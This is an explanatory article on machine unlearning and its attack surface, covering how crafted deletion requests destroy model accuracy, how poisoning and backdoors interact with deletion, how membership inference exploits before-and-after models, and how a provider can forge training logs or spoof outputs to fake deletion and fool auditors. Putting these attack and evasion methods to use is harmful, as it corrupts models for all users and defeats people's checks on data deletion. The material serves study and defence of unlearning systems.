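# Attack goals in machine unlearning: accuracy, targeted behaviour, privacy, cost and fairness

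## Machine unlearning and where it can be attacked

Machine unlearning is a family of methods for removing the influence of particular training data from a trained machine learning model. This is much harder than deleting a record from a database, because training blends every record into one shared set of numerical weights, and erasing the original file leaves those weights unchanged. The provider, meaning the organisation that trains and serves the model, can always replace the model with a new one trained without the record. For a large model, that costs about as much as the first training run, so most research on unlearning looks for a cheaper way to update the existing model.

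Every method and every attack involves the same six objects:

| Symbol | Name | Meaning |
| --- | --- | --- |
| D | Training data | Everything the provider trained on |
| F | Forget set | The part of D that a request asks the provider to remove |
| R | Retain set | The rest of D |
| M(D) | Trained model | The model before any deletion |
| M(R) | Retrained model | A model trained from scratch on R alone |
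| M′ | Unlearned model | What the provider's unlearning procedure produces from M(D) |

Liu, Ye and colleagues (2024), in *Threats, Attacks, and Defenses in Machine Unlearning*, describe the aim as producing an M′ that closely resembles M(R). Exact unlearning meets the strictest version of that aim. Training is partly random, for instance in the order of the examples, so two runs on identical data produce different weights, and comparing M′ with a single retrained model proves little. Bourtoule, Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2019), in *Machine Unlearning*, therefore compare distributions. Under their definition, unlearning is exact if training on D and then removing F yields the same distribution of models as training on R. Approximate unlearning adjusts the existing weights to bring them close to those of a retrained model, often with no guarantee of how close.

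Bourtoule and colleagues also explain why differential privacy, a training technique that limits how far any one record can shift the result, is no substitute for unlearning. It keeps each record's influence small but above zero, and a model could not learn if no record influenced it.

### Three ways to unlearn

The standard exact method is SISA training (sharded, isolated, sliced, aggregated), which Bourtoule and colleagues introduced. The provider splits D into S separate shards and trains one constituent model on each, with no exchange of information between the models. It also divides each shard into slices. Each model trains on its shard's first slice, then on the first two, and so on, and the provider saves the weights before adding each new slice. At query time, the provider combines the constituent models' predictions by vote. To delete a record, the provider finds its shard and slice,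 returns to the weights saved just before that slice was added, and retrains from there without the record. Only that shard's model needs retraining, because the others were not trained on the record.

With S shards of K slices each, the best-case speed-up over full retraining for a single request is (K + 1)S/2, or 510 for 20 shards of 50 slices. Several requests tend to fall in different shards, which quickly reduces the speed-up. Bourtoule and colleagues report a speed-up of 4.63 for 8 requests on Purchase, a dataset of shopping records, and 2.45 for 18 requests on SVHN, a set of house-number photographs, with accuracy losses below two percentage points. On the much harder ImageNet image collection, the speed-up for 39 requests was only 1.36, and top-5 accuracy fell by 19.45 points because each constituent model was trained on too few examples of each class. Starting from a pretrained model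 cut the accuracy loss to about 2 points. Sharding stops saving time once the number of requests reaches about three times the number of shards. It also has to be in place before training starts, so it cannot help with a model already trained in the ordinary way.

Gradient ascent unlearning works on any model trained by gradient descent. Ordinary training lowers the loss, a measure of how badly the model predicts its training examples, by moving the weights θ a small step against the gradient. Gradient ascent takes the step in the opposite direction, using the forget set only. With η for the step size, the rule, as *Label Smoothing Improves Gradient Ascent in LLM Unlearning* gives it (2025), is

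θ ← θ + η ∇L(F; θ)

The loss has no upper limit, so the rule has no built-in stopping point. In experiments on language models, *Negative Preference Optimization* (2024) found that the model's general usefulness quickly dropped to zero and its output became gibberish, while the quality of forgetting improved only briefly and then fell too. Gradient ascent can also remove too little knowledge. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026), a survey, cites evidence that it raises the loss on the forget set but leaves the model's internal representations of that knowledge largely intact.

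A short calculation in *Confess What You Know* (2026) shows how the damage spreads. To first order, one ascent step on F changes the loss on some other dataset X by

ΔL(X) ≈ η ⟨∇L(F), ∇L(X)⟩

where the brackets denote the inner product of the two gradients. If the gradients point in similar directions, forgetting F makes the model worse on X as well. Whoever chooses F therefore has some say over what happens to X. Nothing in the formula requires F to have come from the training data, either: the provider can compute the gradient for any example that somebody submits.

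The influence-function approach estimates where retraining would have ended up and moves the weights there in one step. Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, adapted it from robust statistics. Suppose the weights θ minimise the average loss over n training points, and someone slightly changes how much one point z counts in that average. The minimum moves, and calculus gives the direction and speed. Removing z is the same as lowering its weight by 1/n, which leads to the estimate

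θ(without z) − θ ≈ (1/n) H⁻¹ ∇L(z; θ)

Here H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the average loss. The result is a gradient ascent step on z with a calculated size and a corrected direction. H⁻¹ shortens the step in directions where the other data tightly constrain the weights and lengthens it in directions where they constrain them only weakly.

The derivation assumes that the loss is smooth and strictly convex and that training has reached its single minimum, which is not true of neural networks. Forming and inverting H also takes too much computation for a model with millions of weights, so Koh and Liang approximate the product H⁻¹∇L without forming the matrix. For logistic regression on handwritten digits, their predicted changes in test loss closely matched the changes after real retraining. They were also optimistic about neural networks, but *Revisiting the Fragility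 of Influence Functions* (2023) later found a significant rank correlation with real retraining only for a small fully connected network, and the correlation fell sharply as the number of parameters grew. A provider that uses such an update on a large network therefore has little idea how large the error is. Certified removal, a method for simpler models, bounds the leftover error and adds noise to mask it.

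### Why people ask for deletion

Privacy law first motivated research on machine unlearning. Article 17 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's privacy law, lets people require an organisation to erase their personal data. The European Data Protection Board's report *Implementation of the right to erasure by controllers* (2026) lists six grounds for a request, such as withdrawn consent or unlawful processing, and five exceptions, including freedom of expression and the defence of legal claims. People use this right often, and the board's register holds more than 500 final decisions that involve erasure.

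It is harder to say whether the right extends to a model's weights. In *Ensuring and facilitating the exercise of data subjects’ rights* (2026), dated 5 January, France's data protection authority, CNIL, holds that people can exercise their rights against the model itself unless the model counts as anonymous, which large language models generally do not. CNIL ranks retraining as the most effective response and allows providers to retrain periodically to handle many requests at once. Where retraining would be disproportionate, it recommends filters on the system's output. In one of its examples, a public figure asks to be removed from a large language model, and the provider may in principle refuse because retraining costs so much. In another, an insurance model reveals the financial settlement of a customer's claim, and the provider must in principle offer a solution.

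CNIL ties these refusals to the current state of the art and warns that providers may later have to grant requests they can now refuse. Better unlearning methods would thus expand the legal duty to unlearn. *Models in the dark* (Graßhoff, Hansen and colleagues, 2026) contrasts CNIL's view with that of legal scholars who already reject the cost argument and read Article 17 as a basis for demanding full retraining.

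California is moving in the same direction by statute. Assembly Bill 1008, signed in September 2024, provides that personal information can exist in AI systems capable of outputting it, though *Do LLMs Contain Personal Information?* (Francis, Do and Gray) points to ambiguities in the text. The state's existing deletion right covers only data that a business collected directly from the person. Senate Bill 923 extends it to data from third parties, according to CalPrivacy's *California Legislature Advances Bill to Strengthen Deletion Rights* (2026). The law firm Frankfurt Kurnit lists the bill as signed, and Venable (2026), also a law firm, gives 1 January 2027 as the date it would take effect. A memo from the CPPA (2024), the state's privacy agency, notes that California law does not treat "publicly available information" as personal information, so the extension may matter less for text scraped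 from the web than it appears.

Copyright holders also have an interest in unlearning. *Can AI Unlearn Music?* (Houghton, 2026) relays a warning to musicians from Chris Castle of MusicTechPolicy that a promise to leave their works out of future training does not prove that an existing model has forgotten them. Providers also unlearn for their own reasons, choosing the forget set themselves to remove harmful content, outdated facts or data that an attacker has corrupted. Privacy and copyright requests interest attackers most because they let an outsider choose the forget set.

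### What providers do with requests in late 2026

The large chatbot companies mostly handle individuals' removal requests by controlling what their models output. OpenAI's *Right to be forgotten and personal data removal from ChatGPT* sets out a procedure for keeping personal details out of ChatGPT's responses. Applicants supply links to the relevant chats, their reasons and proof of identity, and OpenAI weighs each request against interests such as freedom of expression. The procedure does not commit OpenAI to changing the model's weights. Anthropic tells applicants that it has limited ability to find one person's information in its training data, and that it uses techniques to make its Claude models less likely to reproduce such data. It keeps conversations that users delete out of future training, but does not promise to remove them from the current model.

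On 29 May 2026 the Delhi High Court held that the right to be forgotten is part of the fundamental right to privacy, in a case about removing or masking personal information in online court records. The case did not concern AI models, but lawyers immediately asked whether the principle would extend to them, and Mishra (2026) collected their answers in *Individual privacy gets into AI tangle*. Nikhil Narendran of the firm Trilegal said that models cannot currently forget specific data completely, and wanted safeguards that stop the information from surfacing. Anshul Verma of SKV Law Offices asked for output filters and auditable compliance records, plus machine unlearning "where feasible".

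The EDPB (2025) described the available unlearning techniques as the result of early-stage academic research, and Graßhoff and colleagues conclude that providers cannot yet meet many GDPR requirements for models by technical means. In October 2026, *Modeling Deletion Requests in Machine Unlearning* (2026) still described deletion from the weights of deployed models as something individuals "may one day" be able to request. Removing data from a large language model's weights at an individual's request therefore looks more like a research programme than a service, and attacks on it are mostly laboratory demonstrations.

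A provider that follows CNIL's advice and periodically retrains without the data of people who objected is doing exact unlearning, so an attack that works against exact unlearning also works there. CNIL also asks providers that filter output using a blacklist of names to check whether the filter changes the output enough to reveal who is on the list.

### Phases, roles and knowledge

Liu and colleagues divide the life of an unlearning service into training, unlearning and post-unlearning phases. They match these with three attacker roles: a data contributor who supplies training examples, a requester who asks for deletions, and a user who queries the model. One person can hold all three roles, for example by uploading photographs to an app, using its image classifier and later requesting that the photographs be deleted. An attacker with more roles can generally mount a stronger attack, whether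 the goal is to cause general errors, produce a chosen behaviour, extract private information or do something else, such as add extra cost.

During training, a contributor can attack the model by poisoning, which means adding crafted examples to the training data to change what the model learns. Some poison lowers overall accuracy, and some makes the model misclassify one particular input, such as a single person's face. A backdoor is a special case in which the poisoned examples carry a trigger, such as a small sticker in the corner of an image. The trained model behaves normally until an input contains the trigger, and then gives the answer the attacker wants. Both attacks are older than unlearning, but a deletion service also lets the contributor choose what the model unlearns and when.

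In the unlearning phase, the model can be attacked through deletion requests. Bourtoule and colleagues analysed SISA mainly for requests spread evenly across the training data, and assumed an honest provider. *Modeling Deletion Requests in Machine Unlearning* argues that requests will not arrive at random, and uses two hypothetical people to show that even honest requests can affect one another. Alice at first sees no reason to request deletion, but her provider updates the model after every request, so she can react if other people's deletions change how it treats her data. Bob's provider processes all requests together, and the model starts to reproduce his personal information only after the final weights are published. Requesters may also coordinate, and an attacker needs only the same ability to observe the model, time requests and work with others.

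Providers also have trouble checking the files people submit with their requests. CNIL lets people identify themselves by sending extra material, such as an image, and does not require a provider that cannot identify individuals to keep its training data just to answer requests. This is sensible for privacy, but a provider without the original data cannot compare a submitted file with them. If it used the file directly in a gradient ascent update, the requester would determine how the model changed.

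Once the unlearned model is in service, an ordinary user can try membership inference, which means using a model's behaviour to decide whether a given record was in its training data. Models often respond more confidently to examples they trained on. An attacker can learn to recognise this pattern by training shadow models, which imitate the provider's model, on data whose membership the attacker knows. Unlearning makes inference easier for someone who has queried both M(D) and M′, because the differences between their answers give evidence about which records are in F. Withdrawing the old model may not prevent this, because, as Graßhoff and colleagues stress, other companies adapt and redistribute models in supply chains that the original developer cannot fully see, and old copies can survive there. The phases can also overlap, since users may query the model while a deletion is pending.

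How much an attacker can do also depends on what they know. A white-box attacker knows the architecture, the weights, the training and unlearning algorithms and the data. A grey-box attacker knows some of these, such as someone who has downloaded the weights but never seen the training set. A black-box attacker sees only what queries return, which may be a full list of confidence scores or a single label. Liu and colleagues add that a black-box attacker cannot modify the training process, but their overview classifies some attacks that plant training data as black-box, so the term is best read as describing what the attacker knows about the model. The term also doesn't cover timing, although a black-box attacker who saved the model's answers from before the deletion is in a very different position from one who did not.

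## Four attack goals and other ways of sorting them

Liu and colleagues sort attacks on unlearning by what the attacker wants, and they name four goals:

| Goal | What the attacker wants | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Untargeted | Wrong predictions, no matter which | A requester submits subtly altered images for deletion, and the update makes the model worse at classifying other images |
| Targeted | A particular error or behaviour, chosen in advance | A contributor requests the deletion of camouflage data, which cancelled the effect of poison, and the model then misidentifies one person's face |
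| Privacy leakage | Extra information about the data that someone asked to delete | A user compares the model's answers from before and after an update and works out whose record the provider removed |
| Others | Anything else, such as higher computing costs or less fairness and utility | A contributor plants examples that force the provider to retrain from scratch more often |

They then classify 20 papers by attack goal and group them into three families. Some papers fall under two goals, so the counts in a row can add up to more than the number of papers in that row.

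| Family | Papers | Untargeted | Targeted | Privacy leakage | Others |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Information leakage | 9 | 0 | 0 | 9 | 1 |
| Malicious unlearning | 8 | 4 | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| Other vulnerabilities | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3 |

The goals seem to divide the field neatly partly because of how the attack families are defined. A paper belongs to the information leakage family because its attack extracts information, so it is almost certain to have a privacy goal. The malicious unlearning papers are more informative. They cover direct attacks, which use only deletion requests, and preconditioned attacks, in which the attacker also prepares the training data. A chosen behaviour is a goal in five of the six papers on preconditioned attacks and two of the three on direct attacks (one paper covers both kinds). Preparing the data may therefore help an attacker steer a model, but it is not essential.

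These counts reflect what researchers study, not how often attacks happen. Only one of the 20 papers has an attacker who wants to raise costs, perhaps because few people have looked for such attacks.

Knowing the attacker's goal also does little to help a provider choose a defence. Liu and colleagues suggest comparing hashes, short digital fingerprints of files, to check that the data in a request were in the training set. This stops direct attacks that submit invented data, whether the attacker wants general errors or one chosen mistake. It does not stop preconditioned attacks, because their requests contain genuine training data.

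### Problems with the four goals

Loss of utility fits two categories. Liu and colleagues list it under "others", but an untargeted attacker also wants lower accuracy. They class one attack as untargeted because its crafted requests make a classifier lose more than it should. They class "over-forgetting" under "others", although it also involves an algorithm removing more than necessary, in this case from a graph neural network (a model for data about linked items), and performance on the remaining links drops.

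Over-forgetting differs mainly in that nobody causes it on purpose. Liu and colleagues attribute it to the algorithm's design. Their fairness entry also describes a side effect, since ensemble methods such as SISA can change how fairly a language model treats different groups even if every request is honest. Yet their table lists a data contributor as the attacker in both cases. Someone might learn to trigger such side effects deliberately, but researchers would first have to show that an attacker can find requests that do so. It would be cleaner to count any general loss of accuracy as untargeted, treat cost and fairness as separate goals, and list accidental side effects elsewhere.

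Some attacks also serve two goals. Two of the malicious unlearning papers describe attacks that aim to cause both general errors and chosen ones. A third paper, on open language models, describes an attack that recovers supposedly deleted knowledge, which counts under both privacy and "others". *Protecting Sensitive Knowledge Under LLM Unlearning* (2026) cites another case, in which duplicated training data undermine several security properties of unlearning at once. The four goals are therefore more useful for describing attackers than techniques.

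The privacy goal is too narrow, because it covers only the data that someone asked to delete. Cohen, Kohen and colleagues (2026), in *Protecting the Undeleted in Machine Unlearning*, show that deletions can expose other people too, even if the provider retrains perfectly after every request. In their simplest example, a provider publishes the median of five salaries, which are 20, 30, 40, 50 and 60 thousand. If the number of salaries is even, it publishes the lower of the two middle values. When Alice, who earns 60, withdraws her data, the published median drops from 40 to 30, which is the salary of somebody who requested nothing.

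An exact median reveals one person's salary even without deletions, so Cohen and colleagues also look for tasks that are safe until deletions start. In one of them, the dataset contains a secret set of numbers between 1 and n, plus 3n copies of every number, all belonging to the attacker. The provider publishes, with some noise for privacy, how many of the numbers occur a number of times that leaves remainder 2 when divided by 3. The attacker can use deletions to ask how many numbers from any chosen group are in the secret set:

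1. The attacker deletes two copies of each number in the group.
2. The count of a number in the secret set now leaves remainder 2, and the count of any other number in the group leaves remainder 1. The published figure is therefore the answer, give or take the noise.
3. The attacker deletes one more copy of each number in the group, which resets the remainders for the next question.

About n such questions are enough to reconstruct the secret set, unless the noise is on the order of √n. This attack requires an unrealistic number of records, but Cohen and colleagues prove that for another task the required number grows only very slowly with the size of the dataset. Their tasks are artificial, and they stress that existing unlearning methods are not necessarily unsafe. They object to using perfect retraining as the definition of security, and propose instead that an attacker who sees the first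 model and then requests deletions should learn nothing about the remaining data beyond what that model and the deleted records already reveal.

*Protecting Sensitive Knowledge Under LLM Unlearning* describes a related danger in language models, where the target is a sensitive entity that no deletion request included. Researchers usually treat collateral damage from unlearning as a loss of utility, but in this case it becomes a targeted attack.

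### The provider who only pretends to delete

Liu and colleagues' attacker roles leave out the provider, which can confirm a deletion it did not carry out. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Machine Unlearning: Taxonomy, Metrics, Applications, Challenges, and Prospects*, list several motives for this, including saving resources, protecting the model's performance and interest in the sensitive data. None of the four goals describes such a false confirmation well, because the model need not make any new errors, nobody has to extract anything from it, and the provider's costs go down. *Towards Reliable Forgetting* (2025), a survey of verification methods, assumes that such a provider controls the whole training pipeline and can alter audit logs or fine-tune the final model to pass a check.

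Inspecting the weights cannot settle the matter, because different data can produce the same weights. Thudi, Jia and colleagues (2021), in *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning*, show how a provider could exploit this. Models usually train on small batches of examples, and each step moves the weights according to the batch's average gradient. An auditor could demand a log of the weights w and the batch B at every step t, and then recompute the steps. The log passes if, at every step,

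‖w(t+1) − g(w(t), B(t))‖ ≤ ε

where g is the training update and ε is a small tolerance for differences in how hardware rounds numbers. To fake the deletion of a record, the provider finds every batch that contained it and searches for a batch without it that has almost the same average gradient. It writes the substitutes into the log and leaves the weights alone. Thudi and colleagues call this forging.

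Larger batches make forging easier. If updates from single examples have total variance σ², the average over b examples has variance σ²/b, and the probability that a batch's update lies at least ε from the mean is at most σ²/(bε²). Large batches therefore tend to produce similar updates whichever examples they contain. Thudi and colleagues tested this on LeNet5, a small neural network, using the MNIST handwritten digits. They drew random batches and kept the one whose update was closest to the original. With batches of 1,000 images, the error was about 10⁻⁶. It stayed below 10⁻⁴ even when all the substitutes came from a pool of 1,000 images, a sixtieth of the training data, so a provider could claim to have deleted nearly everything else.

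Deleting a record can still make a difference even if the model could have come from the retain set alone. The provider picked the substitute batches to imitate a run that did use the record, whereas honest retraining picks batches without regard to it. Thudi and colleagues see some merit in the view that deletion makes no difference here, since forging gives the provider plausible deniability, and they suggest that a training run that is easy to forge may reveal less about individual records. They nevertheless conclude that unlearning is well defined only as a property of the algorithm. The most a provider can prove is that it ran a particular procedure that outsiders can audit.

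Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2024) point out in *Verification of Machine Unlearning is Fragile* that this forgery never changes the weights, which an auditor would notice after a few requests. They built two improved versions and tried them against two checks. One check recomputes the log. In the other, the data owner hides a backdoor trigger in their data before submitting it, later requests its deletion, and tests whether the trigger still works.

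In one version, the provider retrains but replaces any deleted record in a batch with a similar record from the retain set. The log passes with zero error because every step in it took place. In the other version, the provider rewrites the log of the original training run and slightly changes the weights at each step. This produces small errors, mostly below 10⁻³, so the log passes only if the auditor allows some tolerance. The results below are for CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs. The F1 scores, which combine precision and recall on a scale up to 100, come from deleting 10% of the training data, and the backdoor results come from a separate test.

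| What the provider does | F1 on deleted data | F1 on test data | Probability of passing the backdoor check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 100.00 | 85.33 | 5 × 10⁻²⁰ |
| Retrains honestly | 83.60 | 83.12 | 0.998 |
| Retrains with substitutes | 82.40 to 83.81 | 81.85 to 83.08 | 0.997 |
| Rewrites the old log | 100.00 | 85.20 | 3 × 10⁻¹⁶ |

Retraining with substitutes passes both checks, but it takes at least as long as honest retraining and here produces a model that is hardly any better. Zhang and colleagues report larger gains when the deleted data are spread unevenly across the classes. In that setting, using the most similar records as substitutes gave a CIFAR-10 test score of 67.34, against 65.22 for honest retraining, although both scores varied by several points between runs. Rewriting the log is more tempting because it was the fastest option and kept almost all the benefit of the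 deleted data. The backdoor check detects it, but only if the data owner planted a trigger before training, and Li, Zhou and colleagues note that the owner must do this without the provider's knowledge. To the provider, planting a trigger looks much like poisoning the training data.

Most requesters can only query the model, and a provider can fool them without retraining the whole model or forging a log. *Rethinking the Verification of Machine Unlearning* (Zhou, Zhu and Liu, 2026) tested two ways to do this. For a request to delete a whole class, such as every photograph of one person, the provider adjusts only the model's last layer so that its answers about that class look confused. For individual records, the provider leaves the model unchanged, recognises queries about the records it was asked to delete, and replies with answers that the model gave for similar examples outside the training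 data. These methods fooled output-based checks 97.0% of the time for classes and 97.7% for individual records. Controlling outputs, as the large chatbot companies do, is deceptive only if the provider claims to have changed the model itself.

Zhou and colleagues propose comparing the internal activity of the original and updated models on the deleted data, using retained data as a control. Their test was correct for 98.9% of class deletions and 94.9% of record deletions, and it rejected more than 99% of the fakes. The auditor has to run both models in a trusted environment that exposes their internal activity. That could suit a regulator, but an ordinary person requesting deletion has no such access.

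*zkUnlearner* (2025) takes a cryptographic approach, using zero-knowledge proofs, which let a provider show that it carried out a computation correctly without revealing the data. The paper describes verifiable computation in general as an ideal defence against forging. Thudi and colleagues are more cautious, because a provider could retrain on substitute batches and still prove that it did the computation correctly. A proof would also have to cover how the provider chose its batches.

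### Other classifications

Classification schemes differ on where to place attacks that force a provider to retrain. Liu, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *A Survey on Machine Unlearning*, use two categories: information-stealing attacks, which include membership inference and attempts to copy the model, and model-breaking attacks, which include poisoning and backdoors. They count forced retraining as model-breaking because it makes the service less available.

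This scheme makes the source of each weakness easier to see. Stealing exploits differences between the models before and after deletion, and breaking exploits the deletion operation. A provider can reduce the first risk by revealing less in the model's answers, and the second by checking requests and training data. The drawback is that the scheme puts general errors, a single planted mistake and a large computing bill in one category. Liu, Xiong and colleagues also use "privacy risk" very broadly, applying it to every attack in both categories on the grounds that poisoning can lead to leaks.

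The two-way split is still in use. *Correlation-Guided Fast Machine Unlearning via Hessian Analysis* (2026), a paper on network security, considers an attacker who wants either to cause errors through deletion requests or to infer training data. It also assumes that the original training was secure, which rules out every attack that starts with poisoned data, even though such attacks also aim to cause errors. To define a threat, a provider therefore needs to know both the attacker's goals and what the attacker can access or change.

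Attacks can also be sorted by which property of unlearning they damage. Li, Zhou and colleagues say unlearning should provide effectiveness (the influence of the deleted data is gone), efficiency (the provider responds quickly and with few resources), utility (the model still works well on the remaining data) and compatibility with existing models. Forced retraining damages efficiency, untargeted attacks damage utility, and a provider that fakes deletion fails on effectiveness. Unlike the four attack goals, this scheme has an obvious place for both cost attacks and dishonest providers.

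This way of sorting attacks fits privacy less well. A retrained model can be fully effective and still expose a deleted record to someone who kept the old model's answers. Backdoors and unfairness are also easy to miss, because average accuracy can stay high while the model fails on inputs with a trigger or on a small group of people.

*Protecting Sensitive Knowledge Under LLM Unlearning* sorts earlier attacks by harm: activating backdoors, manipulating the unlearning process, and leaking or reconstructing private data. It counts poisoning attacks that weaken certified unlearning as manipulation. It also notes that earlier attacks either need preparation before the deletion or compare the model before and after it. Sorting attacks by this timing may be more useful to a provider than sorting them by harm, since it shows when to look for an attack.

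*How secure is forgetting?* (Shafi K.P., Nicolazzo and colleagues, 2026) sorts papers by technique: backdoors, membership inference, adversarial attacks and inversion, which tries to recover data from a model. It then sorts them by the technique's role, which may be an attack on unlearning, a problem that unlearning can fix, a way to evaluate an unlearning method, or a way to verify a deletion. Of the 18 backdoor papers sorted this way, only four use backdoors against unlearning. Six use unlearning to remove backdoors, six use backdoors to test unlearning methods, and three use them for verification, with one paper counted twice.

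This scheme is useful because it shows how often attackers and defenders use the same tools. However, it has no category for cost. Shafi K.P. and colleagues file forced retraining under backdoors and describe it as a way to plant lasting triggers, while Liu and colleagues describe the same work as an attempt to slow unlearning down and don't mention a trigger. A provider relying on the backdoor label would look for strange predictions, but the first sign of this attack is more likely to be a rising computing bill.

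## Untargeted attack: deletion requests that destroy accuracy

Most research on unlearning assumes that the forget set came from the training data. Huang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Unlearn and Burn*, studied requesters who break this assumption. Their attacker takes photographs from the training data, changes the pixels slightly and submits the altered versions for deletion. When the provider unlearns them by gradient ascent, the model stops working for everybody. In the most successful attacks, accuracy on test images fell to 0.4% on ImageNet and 3.6% on CIFAR-10, where random guessing would have scored 10% because there are ten equally common classes.

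The attacker contributed data, so they hold some genuine training images. They also know which unlearning algorithm the provider uses. A white-box attacker has the model's weights as well, while a black-box attacker can only query the model's loss on chosen examples.

### How the attacker alters the images

Let X be the submitted images and U(X) the model that results from unlearning them. The attacker wants to maximise the loss on the retain set R after the update:

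g(X) = L(R; U(X))

The attacker starts from real training images, simulates the deletion on a copy of the model and measures g. They then adjust every pixel slightly in the direction that raises g, and repeat the process for up to 5,000 rounds. The labels stay the same.

The pixels affect g only through the updated weights, so the attacker has to differentiate through the unlearning step itself. For one step of gradient ascent, θ′ = θ + η ∇L(X; θ), the chain rule gives

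∇g(X) = η [∂∇L(X; θ)/∂X]ᵀ ∇L(R; θ′)

The last factor gives the changes in the weights that would most hurt performance on the retain set. The factor in brackets gives the effect of each pixel on the update to each weight. Multiplying them gives the pixel changes that push the weights in a harmful direction. The bracketed matrix is far too large to store, but standard deep learning software can compute its product with a vector directly. Meta-learning researchers had already used a similar technique to find starting weights that adapt well to new tasks.

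A black-box attacker has to estimate this gradient. They draw random noise Δ, scaled to length one, and try both adding it to the images and subtracting it:

∇g(X) ≈ ½ [g(X + Δ) − g(X − Δ)] Δ

If adding the noise does more harm than subtracting it, the attacker moves the images towards Δ. The attack keeps several candidates at once, tries several random directions for each and discards the worst.

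Calling this attack "black-box" understates the access it needs, because each value of g is the loss of a model that has already unlearned a trial set of images. The provider would have to run thousands of trial deletions for the attacker and report the loss each time, which no ordinary customer can expect. A more realistic attacker would train a shadow model, use it to prepare the images and hope that they also work on the provider's model. Computing power is not much of an obstacle. On a single A100 graphics processor, 1,000 rounds of the white-box attack took about 72 seconds for CIFAR-10 and between 13 and 29 minutes for ImageNet.

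### How much accuracy the model loses

Huang and colleagues attacked a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 and a ResNeXt-50 trained on ImageNet, using deletion requests of 10 to 100 images. The provider used plain gradient ascent or one of two variants. One variant also lowers the loss on the retain set, and the other penalises changes in the model's outputs on that set. Each request fitted into one batch of 128 images, which the provider processed once, so the attacker had only one update to exploit.

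Honest requests did little harm, leaving the CIFAR-10 model with about 98% to 99% accuracy on the retain set and 87% to 88% on test images. The table gives the drop in retain-set accuracy under attack, in percentage points, for plain gradient ascent. Each figure is an average over five randomly chosen starting sets.

| Images submitted | CIFAR-10, white-box | CIFAR-10, black-box | CIFAR-10, prepared on a shadow model | ImageNet, white-box | ImageNet, black-box |
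|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90.7 | 39.0 | 48.4 | 32.0 | 69.0 |
| 20 | 93.2 | 27.0 | 29.4 | 79.6 | 59.5 |
| 50 | 91.9 | 15.6 | 11.6 | 94.8 | 55.8 |
| 100 | 92.4 | 11.9 | 3.6 | 96.7 | 26.4 |

The white-box and black-box figures are close to a best case for the attacker, because Huang and colleagues tried many attack settings for each starting set and kept the most damaging. Some results also vary a lot. With 50 images, the black-box attack on ImageNet had a standard deviation of 46 points, so it seems to have destroyed the model's accuracy from some starting sets and barely reduced it from others.

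The black-box attack gets weaker on larger requests, probably because random noise is a poor guide when there are more pixels to adjust. The abstract overstates the attack's success on CIFAR-10. It puts test accuracy after the attack at 8.5%, and the main text mentions an 89.6% drop on the retain set. The detailed results are more reliable, and for requests that started from training images, their largest drops are 42.06 points on the retain set and 37.96 on test images, which would leave test accuracy at around 50%. Requests that started from random pixels did more damage, but fell well short of an 89.6% drop. The conference version of *Unlearn and Burn* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) repeats the 8.5% in its abstract. For ImageNet, the abstract's figure of 1.3% roughly fits the largest measured drop of 86.32 points.

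The results for the shadow model matter most for an attacker who cannot see the provider's weights. Requests with ten images prepared on the shadow model lowered the target model's accuracy by 48 points on average, but requests with a hundred lowered it by less than 4. Small requests therefore work better for such an attacker, and they are also less conspicuous. This was a fairly easy test of transfer, though, since both models were ResNet-18s trained on CIFAR-10.

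The two variants of gradient ascent offered little protection. The largest white-box drops in accuracy were at least 89 points, and an attacker who prepared 20 images for the wrong variant could still cause a drop of more than 91 points. All three algorithms raise the loss on the submitted images, so these results provide little evidence about unlearning methods that work differently.

The attacker does not need genuine training images. Requests to delete ten images that started as random pixels reduced retain-set accuracy by 67 points in the black-box setting, and ten altered images from a different dataset, CIFAR-100, reduced it by 31 points. But a provider could probably spot these requests because the images don't resemble anything in its training data.

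### Why small changes can do so much damage

Huang and colleagues prove that a similar attack exists for a simple linear classifier. To train it, the provider multiplies each of n examples by its label, +1 or −1, and adds the results to get a vector h. The model labels a new example by the sign of its inner product with h. To unlearn some examples, the provider subtracts their terms from the sum, which gives exactly the retrained model h(R).

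Now suppose the attacker shifts each of the m examples in a request by a distance ε, in the direction of h if the label is +1 and in the opposite direction if it is −1. When the provider subtracts the shifted examples, it also removes some of h:

h′ = h(R) − (εm/‖h‖) h

The length of h is about √n. Once m exceeds about √n/ε, the extra term outweighs the first and the model misclassifies every example in the retain set. With 10,000 training examples of length 1 and shifts of 0.5, slightly more than 200 altered examples would be enough.

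The proof requires data with far more dimensions than examples, and Huang and colleagues caution that it does not directly explain their results for neural networks. They suspect that in those networks, small changes to pixels produce much larger changes in the gradients. *Confess What You Know* gives a similar explanation, in which malicious requests create abnormal gradients that change the weights indiscriminately. The linear example is still useful because its unlearning method is exact when the forget set is genuine but fails completely when it is not. Proving that a method matches retraining therefore does not protect against malicious requests if the proof assumes a genuine forget set.

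A provider that retrains from scratch is safe from altered images, because it uses the request only to decide which records to leave out and never computes on the submitted pixels.

### Checking the submitted images

Comparing file hashes would stop every altered image, because changing a single pixel changes an ordinary cryptographic hash. It would also reject many honest people's requests. JPEG loses some information even at its highest quality setting, and common software saves at a much lower one. Someone who asks a provider to delete a holiday photograph may well have a copy that their phone or a messaging app has compressed again.

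Huang and colleagues therefore tested six checks that allow small differences:

- four perceptual hashes (average, perceptual, difference and wavelet hashing), which give similar codes to images that look alike
- LPIPS, which uses a neural network to measure how similar two images look
- the plain distance between pixel values, for providers that keep all the original images

Each check rejects an image that is too far from the stored originals. The honest requests in the test were JPEG copies of the training images at various quality settings. Huang and colleagues scored each check by the probability that it places a malicious image further from the originals than an honest one, so a score of 0.5 is no better than guessing.

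When the attacker could change the pixels freely, most checks scored above 0.7. When the attacker limited the total change to each image, the attack was slightly less damaging, but scores often fell well below 0.5, meaning that the malicious images were closer to the originals than the honest copies were. LPIPS went from highly effective to the weakest check. Any threshold loose enough to accept the honest copies would also accept most of the malicious images.

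A better protocol uses the submitted image only as a search query. The provider finds the closest image in its stored training data and unlearns that one, so the update never uses the attacker's pixels. *From Anchors to Supervision* (2026) takes a similar approach for language models, where the requester supplies only a minimal description of what to forget and the provider builds the forget set.

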